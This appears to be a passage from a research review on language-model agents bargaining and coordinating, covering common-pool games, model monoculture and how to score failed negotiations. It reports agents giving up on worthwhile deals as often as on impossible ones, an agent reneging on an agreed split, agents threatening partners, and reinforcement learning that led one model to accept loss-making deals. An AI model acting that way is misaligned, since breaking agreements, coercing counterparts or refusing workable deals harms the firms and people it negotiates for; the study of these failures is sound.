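Some agents misunderstood each other's messages. Both sides' projects had the same labels, and in one game the agents argued over whether "project_c" needed stone or gold, although each was describing its own project. Yao and colleagues used a model to label the transcripts. It found that agents had unresolved misunderstandings about the rules or each other's needs in 38.8 percent of the rounds that ended in a clash and 17.1 percent of those that reached the best total. These misunderstandings almost disappeared when the projects were revealed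 in advance.

Broken commitments were harder to fix. The labelling model marked an agent as departing from its stated plan in 41.7 percent of rounds with a clash and 7.4 percent of rounds with the best total. Revealing the projects barely changed how often this happened. The label is broad enough to cover an agent that says it is leaning towards stone and then buys something else, but the transcripts also include clear agreements that one side broke.

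In one of them, the agents had the two projects described above, which compete for stone. Qwen proposed taking 6 stone and leaving 4. Sonnet agreed and submitted its purchase. Qwen then worked out that 10 stone would earn it 27 points and announced that it would take all 10. Sonnet could no longer respond, and both got zero. The original deal would have given Qwen 18 points and Sonnet 9.

In another game, an agent proposed buying 8 wood and leaving 2. When it submitted its purchase, it recalled in its private reasoning roughly how much stone its partner would take, but not its proposal to leave 2 wood, and it bought all 10.

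Neither agent could gain by breaking the agreement if it expected its partner to keep it. Once Sonnet had taken 4 stone, the most Qwen could get was 6. The agreement was therefore self-committing by Farrell and Rabin's test, unlike a promise in a prisoner's dilemma. This supports Yao and colleagues' explanation that the models lose track of what they have agreed. A company could address that problem without changing how its agent bargains, for example by having ordinary software check each purchase against the agreement.

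Other failures lowered the agents' earnings without causing clashes. Agents often stuck with an early arrangement. After 339 rounds with compatible but inferior purchases, pairs repeated the same purchases in the next round 29.2 percent of the time. Yao and colleagues call this stubborn anchoring, but it differs from rigidity because the agents were keeping a deal that worked. After a clash, pairs repeated their joint purchases only 0.6 percent of the time. If both agents were equally likely to repeat a purchase and decided independently, each would have done so after about 8 percent of clashes. This does not measure rigidity directly, because each round had a new prize, as in Affonso's demand games.

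Agents also defaulted to equal splits. Both requested the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5 percent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds fell short of the best total. In the stone example, taking 5 each earns 9 for the first agent and 13 for the second, which is 7 points below the best total of 29. But reaching 29 leaves one agent with only 2, so an agent told to maximize its own reward has good reason to prefer the equal split. Scoring the agents by their total counts the equal split as a mistake, though it may reflect a disagreement about fairness.

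The agents could have avoided the problem by taking turns. Alternating who gets the stone over two rounds would earn each agent 29, while two equal splits would earn them 18 and 26. But in games where the projects stayed the same, the agent with the higher reward changed in only 16.3 percent of consecutive rounds, and the agents alternated throughout in 2.2 percent of games.

Clashes reduced earnings much more than these habits did. At a ratio of 0.5, self-play pairs that could talk lost 36.8 percent of the best total. They clashed in 30.5 percent of rounds and earned nothing in those rounds, so clashes account for roughly five-sixths of the loss.

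### A game in which messages did not help

An earlier experiment found no such benefit. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Alessio Buscemi and colleagues had copies of GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play the battle of the sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7. In the version with communication, each agent sent one message before choosing.

Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o went from almost never coordinating to coordinating moderately often. With messages, it improved only slightly and remained below the level it reached without them. Llama improved modestly without messages and got slightly worse with them. In Vietnamese, Llama earned at least as much with messages as without them, but in English and Arabic it often earned slightly less.

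Farrell's model predicts that one round of talk will raise the coordination rate from 48 to 71 percent with these payoffs, so the conflict of interest alone does not explain the shortfall. But the evidence that messages made things worse is weak, because each configuration had only ten runs and the margins of error were wide. The researchers also told every agent to be either cooperative or selfish, and a selfish agent may use its message to insist on its favourite.

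The two games also give agents different things to talk about. Both agents in the battle of the sexes know all the payoffs, so they can use messages only to announce a plan or try to persuade each other. In the common-pool game, agents can discover that they want different resources. They also have up to five messages each, so they can answer a proposal or withdraw one. One message each may be enough to reveal a conflict but not to resolve it. Giving GPT-4o several messages in the battle of the sexes, or limiting agents in the common-pool game to one each, would test this explanation.

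### Announcing a demand first

Messages can also help one agent claim more. In one common-pool game, an agent offered to buy 6 of the 10 units of a resource if its partner promised to buy only 4, and threatened to buy all 10 otherwise. The partner promised. Carrying out the threat would have earned the first agent nothing if its partner wanted any units, but the threat could still work on a partner that believed it. Such language appeared in only 2.4 percent of rounds.

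Some models may be easier to exploit than others. When a partner explicitly proposed what a model should take, Sonnet accepted 44 percent of the time, Qwen 32 percent and GPT-5 Mini 21 percent. Agents usually made these proposals in the first message, before either side had explained its needs. Accepting is often sensible, but a developer who knew that the other agent would usually accept could have its own agent open by claiming more.

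Announcing a demand in advance works only if the other player adapts to it. In Ellingsen and Östling's level-k model, a level-1 player believes the other's announcement and adapts. A level-2 player expects this, so it announces its favourite outcome and insists on it whatever the other says. If both can talk, two level-2 players always clash. Two level-3 players each expect the other to insist, so both give way, which also fails in the battle of the sexes.

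Talk can both prevent clashes and encourage them. In a simplified example, two agents divide 100. A fraction *f* of agents announce a demand of 60 and ignore any reply. The others ask for 50, or for 40 if they hear a demand for 60. With talk, only two insistent agents clash, so the disagreement rate is *f*². Without talk, nobody hears the larger demand in time, so an encounter fails whenever at least one agent is insistent. If 30 percent of agents are insistent, talk cuts the disagreement rate from 51 to 9 percent. But talk also lets insistent agents get 60 from those who yield, which could lead more agents to insist and so cause more clashes.

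But talk also gives developers a reason to build insistent agents. Without it, an agent that asks for 60 always clashes with partners that ask for 50, so nobody gains by insisting. With talk, if a share *f* of agents insist, insisting earns 60 × (1 − *f*) on average and adapting earns 40*f* + 50 × (1 − *f*). Insisting earns more until 20 percent of agents do it, at which point 4 percent of encounters fail. If insistent agents could claim 75 and leave 25, half of all agents would insist and a quarter of encounters would fail. The earlier model of attempted commitment gives the same result when attempts always succeed, although here the announcements are not binding and insistent agents are built to ignore them.

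Whether talk reduces disagreement therefore depends on what would happen without it. If two agents follow different fairness norms, as the purchasing agents with demands of 60 and 50 did, they will clash unless one learns of the other's demand and adapts. If nearly everyone already asks for 50, talk can prevent few clashes, and the chance to announce a larger demand may create more. Fischer and colleagues found this second pattern in an experiment with binding announcements, where human subjects failed to agree more often when the other player was more likely to see the first player's demand.

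To predict how often agents that can talk will fail to agree, a researcher needs to know what each one announces, how often it follows through, and how much it lowers its demand after hearing a larger one. Yao and colleagues swapped which agent spoke first and published their transcripts, so anyone could check whether the first speaker earned more and whether pairs failed to agree more often when both opened with large demands.

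## Pairing copies of one model or different models

Two companies negotiating with each other may have bought their agents from the same developer. A monoculture is a population of agents that run on the same model or very similar ones. Whether a monoculture produces more incompatible demands than a mixed population depends on the game.

Replacing a copy with a different model can eliminate clashes or guarantee them. In the earlier example of agents that always make the same demand, two copies that each ask for 60 always clash, but replacing one with a model that asks for 40 eliminates the clashes. Two copies that each ask for 50 never clash, but they always would if one were replaced with a model that asks for 60.

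Pairing copies of one model helps avoid incompatible demands when both copies follow a rule that determines each side's share. For example, if two companies contributed 70 and 30 percent of an order, copies that both divide in proportion to contribution will ask for 70 and 30 percent. Pairing different models helps when one side must take the larger share and nothing indicates which, because copies that reason alike may both claim it.

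Pairing a firm model with a soft one also produces fewer failures than the average of the two same-model pairings. Suppose half of all encounters begin with a clash, and a concession by either side settles it. The failure rate is then half the product of the probabilities that each model holds its demand. If that probability is 0.9 for a firm model and 0.1 for a soft one, two firm copies fail in 40.5 percent of encounters, two soft copies in 0.5 percent, and a mixed pair in 4.5 percent. The mixed rate is far below the 20.5 percent average of the other two, but above the rate for soft copies. Under this formula, the mixed rate is always the square root of the product of the two same-model rates, so it must lie between them.

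### Naming the same thing or different things

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (April 2026), Gonzalo Ballestero, Hadi Hosseini and colleagues asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. One version of the task accepted any valid answer, another rewarded players for matching a partner's answer, and a third rewarded them for giving a different answer from their partner's. Each model answered each of the 12 questions 50 times per version, with no memory of its earlier answers.

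Their agreement rate, the probability that two players give the same answer, extends the coordination index to pairs of different models:

agreement rate = the sum of *P*(first player gives *r*) × *P*(second player gives *r*) over every answer *r*.

Suppose model A names Paris 80 percent of the time and Tokyo otherwise, while model B names Paris 40 percent of the time and Tokyo otherwise. Two copies of A give the same answer 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), two copies of B do so 52 percent of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), and A and B do so 44 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6).

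| Average agreement rate | Copies of one model | Different models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any valid answer** | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| **Reward for matching** | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| **Reward for differing** | 27% | 9% | 4% |

Models were better than people at matching and worse at differing, and copies of one model were the best at matching and the worst at differing. Apart from sampling error, the direction of the gap between copies and different models is mathematically certain if the models answer independently, because two models' agreement rate with each other cannot exceed the average of their rates with their own copies. The shortfall is half the sum of the squared differences between their answer probabilities. For A and B, that is half of 0.4² + 0.4², or 16 points, the gap between 60 percent for copies and 44 percent for the mixed pair.

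The gap was similar in all three versions of the experiment, at 18 to 21 points. Swapping a copy for a different model lowered the success rate by 19 points when the task was to match and raised it by 18 points when the task was to differ.

Ballestero and colleagues distinguish similarity that exists without any reward from similarity that agents adjust in response to a reward. The models showed both. The number 1 made up 5.8 percent of their answers when any number was acceptable and 78.8 percent when they had to match. When they had to differ, they matched less often, but some adjusted very little. Copies of Gemma 3 27B still gave the same answer 93 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Models that reason before answering were generally better at differing and about as good at matching.

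Copies can give different answers much more often if they change their method. In another version, each model listed up to 100 valid answers and then picked one at random. When both copies did this, they gave the same answer 12 percent of the time. When only one did and the other simply tried to differ, they gave the same answer 4 percent of the time, about the same as people. How often copies match therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

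Most changes that make copies less alike help with one task but hurt the other. Lower temperatures raised agreement in every version of the task. Giving the models the personal characteristics of human participants made them behave more like people, but across all pairings it hurt matching and did not improve differing.

These rates are not forecasts for bargaining, because the players had no reason to prefer one answer to another and most questions had many possible answers. Two players who name cities at random will almost always differ, whereas two negotiators deciding who gets the larger share have only two roles to choose from and will pick the same one half the time if they choose at random.

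### Copies that have to take different roles

Sinishaw and colleagues at McGill University (August 2026) ran one-round games between copies of one model. These games had fewer options, between two and ten, and some had real conflicts of interest. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination.

The score compares the pair's total payoff with that of the worst symmetric equilibrium, in which both players use the same strategy. A score of 0 means the total matches that equilibrium's, 1 means it is the best possible and −1 means it is the worst possible. For example, a battle of the sexes might pay (3, 2) or (2, 3) if the players match and nothing otherwise. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses its favourite 60 percent of the time, and the players match in 48 percent of encounters. A score of −0.88 would mean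 they match in only about 6 percent.

Gemma 4 e4B, a small open-weight model, averaged −0.88 in battle of the sexes, and several other open-weight models also scored well below zero. Anti-coordination, in which both players gain by choosing different actions, was even harder, and three of the Gemma models scored below −0.5. In a game with two equally good ways to differ and no payoff for matching, that score would mean the players differed in less than a quarter of encounters, compared with half if each had tossed a coin.

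The two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination and between 0.47 and 0.60 in battle of the sexes. In the (3, 2) example, the battle of the sexes scores would mean matching in 72 to 79 percent of encounters.

A score of 0.86 in anti-coordination is too high for copies with identical prompts. Two copies that receive the same information and choose independently have the same probability of choosing each action. With two actions, they can differ at most half the time, which gives a score of 0. If their choices are deterministic, they never differ. *LoopBench* (2025), which tests whether agents arranged in a ring can choose different colours from their neighbours, leaves out deterministic greedy rules because they provably fail when every agent is in an identical position.

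The frontier models must therefore have used some difference between their prompts. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player index to break the tie, but also that they queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. A model could use those labels to give each player a different action, and its copy could work out the same assignment. If so, the frontier models succeeded by applying a shared rule to different roles, and the weaker models had the same labels but failed to use them.

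The researchers told every model that its partner was a copy, so the study does not show whether knowing this helped. Ballestero and colleagues tested this directly and found that telling models they faced an identical copy changed the average agreement rate by about two points in the helpful direction for both matching and differing. Neither change was statistically significant, but models without a reasoning step did get significantly better at differing.

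The McGill study also included no mixed pairs, so its results do not show whether such pairs would have done better. The results also do not establish that larger models are better at taking different roles. Size did not predict success among the open-weight models, which ranged from 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the frontier models ran on different systems with a different number of trials.

An experiment with mixed pairs suggests that a convention about roles can matter more than whether the partners are copies. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open-weight models play 50 rounds of battle of the sexes. The players chose between opera, which player A preferred, and football, which player B preferred. When the models answered without reasoning first, 11 of the 12 mixed pairings settled mostly or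 entirely on opera. This happened whichever model was player A, and copies that coordinated also settled on opera.

The models may have favoured opera because it was listed first. Either way, they avoided clashes because they shared a habit that gave one side the better outcome. When they reasoned before choosing, player B began to press for football and coordination generally got worse. A company whose agent was always player B would have good reason to encourage it to press for football.

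### Similar models dividing a dollar

Some different models are much more alike than others, so pairings range from copies of one model to very dissimilar models. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (June 2026), Yujin Potter, Seun Eisape and colleagues measured the similarity between models and related it to earnings in a Nash demand game. They paired 23 open-weight models in all 276 combinations, including each model with itself. Each pair divided $1 in each of five rounds, and after every round the players saw each other's demand and reasoning.

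To measure how similar two models were, the researchers gave both the same texts and recorded their internal activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes a text. They then compared how the two models' activations varied from text to text. Similarity scores could range from 0 to 1, and the pairs tested scored between 0.106 and 0.92. The lowest score was for two sizes of Gemma 3, so models from the same family are not necessarily similar.

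More similar pairs earned more. With similarity measured on encyclopedia text, the fitted relationship was

average earnings per player = $1.47 + $0.44 × similarity.

The fitted line predicts $1.52 for the least similar pair and $1.87 for the most similar. Players who always divided the dollar exactly would average $2.50. The 95 percent confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.21 to 0.67. Measuring similarity on mathematical problems or on questions about common misconceptions gave slopes of 0.23 to 0.26, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

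The result fits the idea that similarity helps models agree when a shared rule can settle the division. Neither player had contributed more or had a better alternative, so an equal split was an obvious rule. Two models that understand the game the same way should settle on that split more easily.

Potter and colleagues checked whether similar models earned more only because they asked for similar amounts. After they controlled for the gap between the two demands, the slope was almost unchanged at 0.435, and the gap had no significant effect.

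This does not rule out an explanation based on the demands, because whether they clash depends on their sum. Demands of 60 and 60 cents have no gap but clash, while 60 and 40 have a gap of 20 and divide the dollar exactly. Similar models might earn more because their demands more often add up to just under a dollar, and controlling for the gap would not account for this. A better control would be how far the demands' sum was above or below $1.

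Earnings also combine two kinds of loss:

pair's average earnings per round = (1 − clash rate) × average amount claimed when the demands fit.

The most similar pair is predicted to earn a combined 75 cents per round. The players could earn this by clashing in a quarter of the rounds and dividing the whole dollar in the rest, or by never clashing and each asking for 37.5 cents. The least similar pair's 61 cents is just as ambiguous. The sample game with Phi-3-medium, described earlier, included losses both from clashes and from demands that added up to less than a dollar.

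The study therefore shows that similar models divide a dollar more profitably, but not that they make incompatible demands less often. The researchers have released their data, so others could separate the two losses and check whether the advantage was present in the first round. If it appeared only later, similar models may have been better at learning from each other's explanations.

### Mixed pairs that clashed less

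The common-pool experiment in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* seems to show the opposite. When goals conflicted most, each mixed pairing clashed less often than either of its models did when paired with a copy of itself. The explanations worth testing are chance, model strength, the structure of the game and the opportunity to talk.

Chance could account for part of the pattern. The largest advantage was for Claude Sonnet 4.5 paired with GPT-5 Mini, which had a clash rate of 10.6 percent, compared with 22.7 percent for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. This difference is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Rounds within one game might not be independent, which would make the data less informative than this calculation assumes. But pairs earned a positive score in 83.3 percent of the rounds that followed a clash, so a pair that had just clashed was about as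 likely to succeed as any other.

The other two mixed pairings clashed less often than copies of their better model by only 5.8 and 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. There is much stronger evidence for the weaker claim that mixed pairs clash less often than copies on average. Across all three models, mixed pairs clashed in 19 percent of high-conflict rounds and copies in 30.5 percent, a difference of about four standard errors.

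Differences in model strength alone would not produce this pattern. If each model had a fixed tendency to cause or avoid clashes, and these tendencies multiplied like the rigidities in the earlier example, each mixed rate would be the square root of the product of the two same-model rates. This predicts rates of 26, 30 and 34 percent for the three mixed pairings, but the observed rates were 10.6, 16.9 and 29.4 percent. The observed rate was also below the predicted one for every mixed pairing at the two lower levels of conflict, so pairing copies seems to have added a problem beyond each model's own tendency to clash.

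One possibility is that copies tended to choose the same plan. Suppose two plans are equally good for each agent, but the agents clash over a scarce resource if they both choose the same one. A model that always prefers the first plan will clash with its copy, as will a model that always prefers the second, but the two models won't clash with each other. A mixed pair can therefore do better than both same-model pairs, which is impossible under the formula above when one agent is firm and the other is soft.

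Firm and yielding roles may still have contributed. Sonnet accepted its partner's explicit proposals most often and GPT-5 Mini least often, and the pairing of the two had the lowest clash rate. But in the other two pairings, the models' acceptance rates differed by almost the same amount, and the clash rates were very different. The difference in willingness to accept alone therefore does not explain the results.

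If the structure of the game explains why mixed pairs clash less often than copies, using different models should help most when the agents' goals conflict. As expected, the absolute reduction in clashes was larger at the highest level of conflict (11.5 points) than when goals were fully compatible (3.8 points), but the proportional reduction was about 40 percent at every level. Game structure could still explain this, because even agents with compatible goals must avoid choosing plans that use up the same resource.

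Yao and colleagues ran the games without talk only between copies of the same model, so nobody knows whether mixed pairs would have had the same advantage in those games. Talk should help copies take different roles, because one of them speaks first, so their higher clash rate is more surprising with talk than it would be without it. Mixed pairs also had an advantage in the *GT-HarmBench* battle of the sexes, where agents did not communicate, which is some evidence that the advantage does not depend on talk.

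The most plausible reason these results differ from those of Potter and colleagues is the structure of the games. When dividing a dollar, both players can follow the same rule and ask for the same amount, but sharing a pool often requires them to choose different things. However, the two studies also used different models, and only one let the agents talk before each round. The cleanest test would be to run the same models through both games, with and without talk.

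### Monoculture in a market

A company usually cannot choose its partner's model, but it can choose its own in response to what others use. If a fraction *x* of companies use model A and the rest use model B, and companies meet at random, then

market clash rate = *x*² × (A with A) + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × (A with B) + (1 − *x*)² × (B with B).

With the high-conflict rates for Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini, the market clash rate would be 30 percent if every company used Sonnet and 22.7 percent if every company used GPT-5 Mini. It would be lowest, at about 18 percent, if 38 percent of companies used Sonnet and the rest used GPT-5 Mini. Companies that cared only about avoiding clashes could reach this mixture without coordinating. In a market where everyone used GPT-5 Mini, the first company to switch to Sonnet would cut its own clash rate from 22.7 to 10.6 percent. Others would have a reason to follow until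 companies had the same clash rate with either model, which also happens when 38 percent use Sonnet.

The incentives are reversed when models follow different fairness rules. Suppose one model always divides assets in proportion to claims and the other always divides them equally, as in the bankruptcy example. Copies never clash, but a mixed pair clashes if the proportional agent represents the larger creditor, which happens half the time if roles are random. The market clash rate is then *x*(1 − *x*), which is zero when all companies use the same model and 25 percent when the market is evenly divided. If 80 percent of companies use the proportional model, they clash in 10 percent of their encounters, while companies with the other model clash in 40 percent. Companies in the minority therefore have a strong reason to switch to the majority's model, even if they consider its rule unfair.

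A monoculture can thus prevent clashes over which rule to follow but make clashes over who takes which role more likely. Ballestero and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff, in which similarity helps agents match each other's choices but makes the whole system fragile when it depends on agents making different choices. The system is fragile because failures are shared as well as more frequent on average. If a model always claims the larger share, every pair of copies fails in the same situation, and a company cannot avoid the problem by finding another partner that uses the same model.

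Companies might keep the benefits of a shared model by giving its copies different roles. A trading platform could randomly label one agent A and the other B before each encounter, with A getting the larger share. Over many encounters, each company would get the larger share about half the time. The habit that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos observed suggests some models would follow such a convention, at least when they answer without reasoning.

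But labels may not be enough. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a "symmetry trap", in which copies that act simultaneously without communicating fail both to divide contested targets and to converge on shared ones. It finds that a public role can leave copies choosing the same target when they need to divide, and that trying to predict each other can lead them to different targets when they need to converge. It proposes that agents instead reason from the situation they share. For negotiators, the platform would probably have to state both who holds each role and what that role is entitled to.

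## Telling a wasteful impasse from a justified refusal

In most of the games described so far, both players could gain from a deal, so every failure to agree was a loss. In real negotiations, there may be no deal that benefits both sides. For example, a seller who needs at least 80 and a buyer who can pay at most 70 should not trade, and an agent that walks away is right to do so. A raw no-deal rate counts this refusal as a failure, so it can make a careful agent look worse than a reckless one.

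*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) defines the zone of possible agreement as the range of prices from the least the seller will accept to the most the buyer will pay. If the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 90, the zone runs from 60 to 90, and a sale creates a joint gain of 30. If the seller's limit is above the buyer's, there is no zone. Every encounter falls into one of four cases, depending on whether a zone exists and whether the parties reach a deal.

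| | A deal could benefit both sides | No deal could benefit both sides |
|---|---|---|
| **Deal** | Worthwhile deal | Loss-making deal |
| **No deal** | Inefficient impasse | Warranted no-deal |

A firm can also lose from a deal even when a zone of possible agreement exists. If the zone runs from 60 to 90 and the buyer agrees to pay 95, the buyer would have done better to walk away.

If agents never accept a loss, the bottom row of the table adds up to

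no-deal rate = share of encounters without a zone + share with a zone × inefficient impasse rate.

Only the last term depends on how the agents bargain. If the seller will not accept less than 80 and the buyer will not pay more than 70, making the agents less rigid cannot produce a deal within both limits. A company whose agent starts failing to reach deals more often may have entered a market where buyers have smaller budgets.

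### Two agents with the same no-deal rate

Suppose two selling agents each have 100 encounters, and a worthwhile deal is possible in 70 of them.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Worthwhile deals** | 68 | 49 |
| **Inefficient impasses** | 2 | 21 |
| **Warranted no-deals** | 28 | 9 |
| **Loss-making deals** | 2 | 21 |
| **No-deal rate** | 30% | 30% |
| **Inefficient impasse rate** | 3% | 30% |

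The last row divides inefficient impasses by the 70 encounters in which a deal was possible. Agents A and B have the same no-deal rate, but B misses ten times as many possible deals and accepts ten times as many losses because it refuses 30 percent of the time whether or not a deal is possible.

The same confusion can affect training. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models to bargain, first by imitating example negotiations and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The outcome-based part of the reward was the agent's share of the gain from a deal, and it was zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss. The agent therefore had no direct incentive to choose a justified refusal over a bad deal. When the smaller model was selling to o3-mini and no worthwhile deal existed, it accepted a loss in 0.25 percent of encounters after the imitation stage and 6.5 percent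 after reinforcement learning. The larger model never exceeded 0.25 percent, so the flaw in the reward does not affect every agent equally.

### Why some missed deals are unavoidable

Even a perfect negotiator may miss worthwhile deals if neither side knows the other's limit. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade if it must also give both sides a reason to reveal their true limits, leave neither worse off than walking away, and run without an outside subsidy (as summarized by Bergemann and colleagues). The theorem applies when the possible limits overlap, so that the two sides cannot be sure a worthwhile deal exists.

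A standard example shows how large the effect can be. The seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each side knows only its own. Both submit a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. Every worthwhile trade would happen if both sides submitted their true figures, but each can get a better price by misstating its own. If the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer honestly offers 60, a seller that asks for 40 gets 50, while one that asks for 50 gets 55.

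In the best-known equilibrium, a seller with cost *s* asks for 25 + ⅔*s*, and a buyer with value *b* offers 8⅓ + ⅔*b*. With a cost of 40 and a value of 60, the seller asks for about 52 and the buyer offers about 48, so they miss a joint gain of 20. They trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. They miss about 44 percent of worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable, so the loss is only about 16 percent of the total possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure satisfying their conditions could capture more of the gain in this example.

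An evaluator should therefore compare agents' results with the best achievable result, which in this example still includes many missed deals. In other settings, zero missed deals is a fair target. For example, if both sides know that the seller's cost is never above 40 and the buyer's value is never below 60, a fixed price of 50 always benefits both.

Bergemann and colleagues also had five models from 2025 or earlier play 15,000 negotiations in every combination of buyer and seller. When a worthwhile deal existed, each model reached a deal between 86 and 98 percent of the time on average in each role. That is well above the 56 percent in the example, but buyers' limits were often far above sellers' costs, which makes agreement easier. We would need to calculate the best achievable rate for the study's own range of limits to judge how close the models came to it.

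The models seldom traded in encounters where no worthwhile deal existed. How often they did, like how often they clashed, depended on which two models were paired. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 percent of these encounters when the buyer was o3, compared with an average of 2.3 percent across all buyers.

### Agents that gave up whether or not a deal existed

Lee (2026), in *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, tested whether agents from different organisations could save money by using a compressed notation instead of English. The agents bargained over five terms of a software purchase: number of seats, unit price, contract length, support level and start date. Lee checked all 1,440 possible combinations of these terms against both sides' limits, so he knew whether any deal was acceptable to both. A third of the planned encounters had no such deal.

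Lee scored an impasse as correct if no acceptable deal existed and as a "search failure" if one did. A deal outside either side's limits counted as an error. The main pair of negotiators was GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two small models with reasoning switched off. They bargained in English, a notation they first had to negotiate, or a notation Lee supplied. The rates for encounters without an acceptable deal can be calculated from Lee's totals.

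| | English | Negotiated notation | Supplied notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reached a deal** | 1 of 118 | 9 of 135 | 0 of 112 |
| **Impasse when a deal existed** | 51% | 78% | 81% |
| **Impasse when no deal existed** | 63% | 80% | 84% |
| **Ran out of turns** | 44% | 15% | 18% |

With either notation, the agents declared an impasse about as often when an acceptable deal existed as when none did. Their refusals resembled agent B's, and an evaluator who looked only at encounters with no acceptable deal would have judged the agents fairly prudent.

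English mostly changed how the talks failed, although the table also seems to show that it prevented many inefficient impasses. English-speaking agents ran out of turns more often, but they still missed at least 76 of the 77 possible deals. Agents that negotiated a notation missed at least 81 of 90, and agents with a supplied notation missed all 75.

Agreeing on a notation did not help the agents much with bargaining. They adopted a notation in 121 of the 135 encounters but reached only nine deals, and Lee's figures imply that only two of those were acceptable to both sides. The negotiated notation cut the combined bill to 52 percent of the cost in English, mainly because the talks ended sooner, so a company that looked only at costs might have judged it a success.

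Even the share of correct outcomes can mislead. An agent that always declared an impasse immediately would be correct whenever no deal existed, or about a third of the time. In an earlier run with three pairs of models, Lee's software imposed the notation after two turns without letting the agents negotiate over it. These agents had the highest share of correct outcomes, 34 percent compared with 22 percent in English. But when a deal existed, they also declared an impasse more often, 70 percent of the time compared with 42 percent in English. Lee warns against ranking the conditions by their share of correct outcomes.

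Lee's "search failure" category also covers more than inefficient impasses. It includes negotiations that ran out of time when no deal existed, in which the agents were right not to agree. In the earlier run, at least 36 of the 274 search failures in English were of this kind. Even when a deal existed, an impasse does not prove that the agents' demands were incompatible to the end, because two flexible agents could fail to find an acceptable combination among 1,440 in a limited number of turns. Lee's results therefore show the value of knowing which deals were possible, but they do not measure how often firmness caused the failures.

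### When a deal was always possible

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the supply-chain study, no refusal to trade could be justified. The product cost 30 to make and sold for 60. Both sides knew this, but only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Nine models each negotiated with copies of themselves over how many units to order and what to pay, in 2,160 negotiations overall. The benchmark was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a prediction of what rational bargainers would do if they learned from each other's offers. In that equilibrium, every pair agrees, after an average of 1.25 rounds.

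The models reached a deal in 98.9 percent of negotiations, and only 24 negotiations failed. But 138 of the deals gave one side an expected loss, so only 92.5 percent of negotiations ended in a deal that was profitable for both sides. The losses were concentrated among the weakest models. GPT-4o-mini's negotiations produced a loss-making deal 36 percent of the time, while those of the three strongest models never did. In most of the loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than the goods were likely to earn.

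Failed talks accounted for about a quarter of the value lost relative to the best possible contracts. Another 63 percent came from deals that were profitable for both sides but had poor terms, such as the wrong quantity, and the remaining 12 percent came from loss-making deals. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) similarly found that the most successful model reached agreements close to the largest possible total gain only 21.2 percent of the time.

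Delay can lose more value than either impasse or poor terms, and the deal rate does not measure that loss. The supply-chain agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time but took about three rounds to agree. When the study reduced the value of later deals, they kept only 66 percent of the possible gain, compared with 96 percent for the benchmark.

### Testing against a partner with known limits

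When two language models fail to agree, it can be hard to tell which one caused the failure. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one model with a simulated partner whose limits and decision rules the evaluator knows. They tested 13 models on their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, in 1,800 price negotiations each. A deal was possible in two-thirds of the negotiations, so a perfect agent would end 33.3 percent of them without a deal.

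| | Deals when possible | Deals when none was worthwhile | Overall no-deal rate | Agent's share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 99.3% | 0% | 33.8% | 69% |
| **Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro** | 99.9% | 0% | 33.4% | 52% |
| **Qwen3.6-Plus** | 98.2% | 0.17% | 34.5% | 60% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 52.2% | 0% | 65.2% | 19% |

GPT-4o-mini avoided every bad deal but missed nearly half the good ones, so it would have scored perfectly on a test of justified refusals alone. Doubao almost never missed a deal, but it got less out of each one than Claude did. A smaller share matters to the company that owns the agent, but it doesn't add to the inefficient impasse rate, because the rest goes to the partner and isn't wasted.

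These high deal rates may not hold when two language models negotiate with each other. The simulated partner never walks away from an offer that beats its own limit, whereas an agent committed to a fairness norm might.

The main test also told each agent its exact limit. In a harder version, agents had to use resale values, delivery costs and overheads to work out whether a deal was profitable. GPT-4o-mini walked away too often, from 66 percent of the scenarios, and still lost money on about a third of the deals it made. It missed 80 percent of the available profit, compared with 29 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that respects a stated limit may still accept or refuse the wrong deals when it has to calculate the limit itself.

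### Hard cases

Outside a laboratory, an evaluator may not know either side's limit. Asking after the talks is unreliable, because a negotiator who has just walked away has a reason to say that no deal was possible. A company could instead record its limit privately before the talks and update it if a better alternative appears. If the limits are still uncertain, the evaluator can report a range. For example, if 40 of 100 failed talks clearly had a zone of possible agreement, 35 clearly did not, and 25 were unclear, then between 40 and 65 of the impasses were inefficient.

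*PieArena* notes that a party with nothing to gain from a deal may rationally walk away because of risk, effort or reputation. The same concerns could outweigh a gain of 1 or 2. An evaluator should therefore count an impasse as inefficient only if the missed gain exceeds a margin that reflects these concerns. Rejecting a valuable deal because it falls short of an equal split should still count as inefficient.

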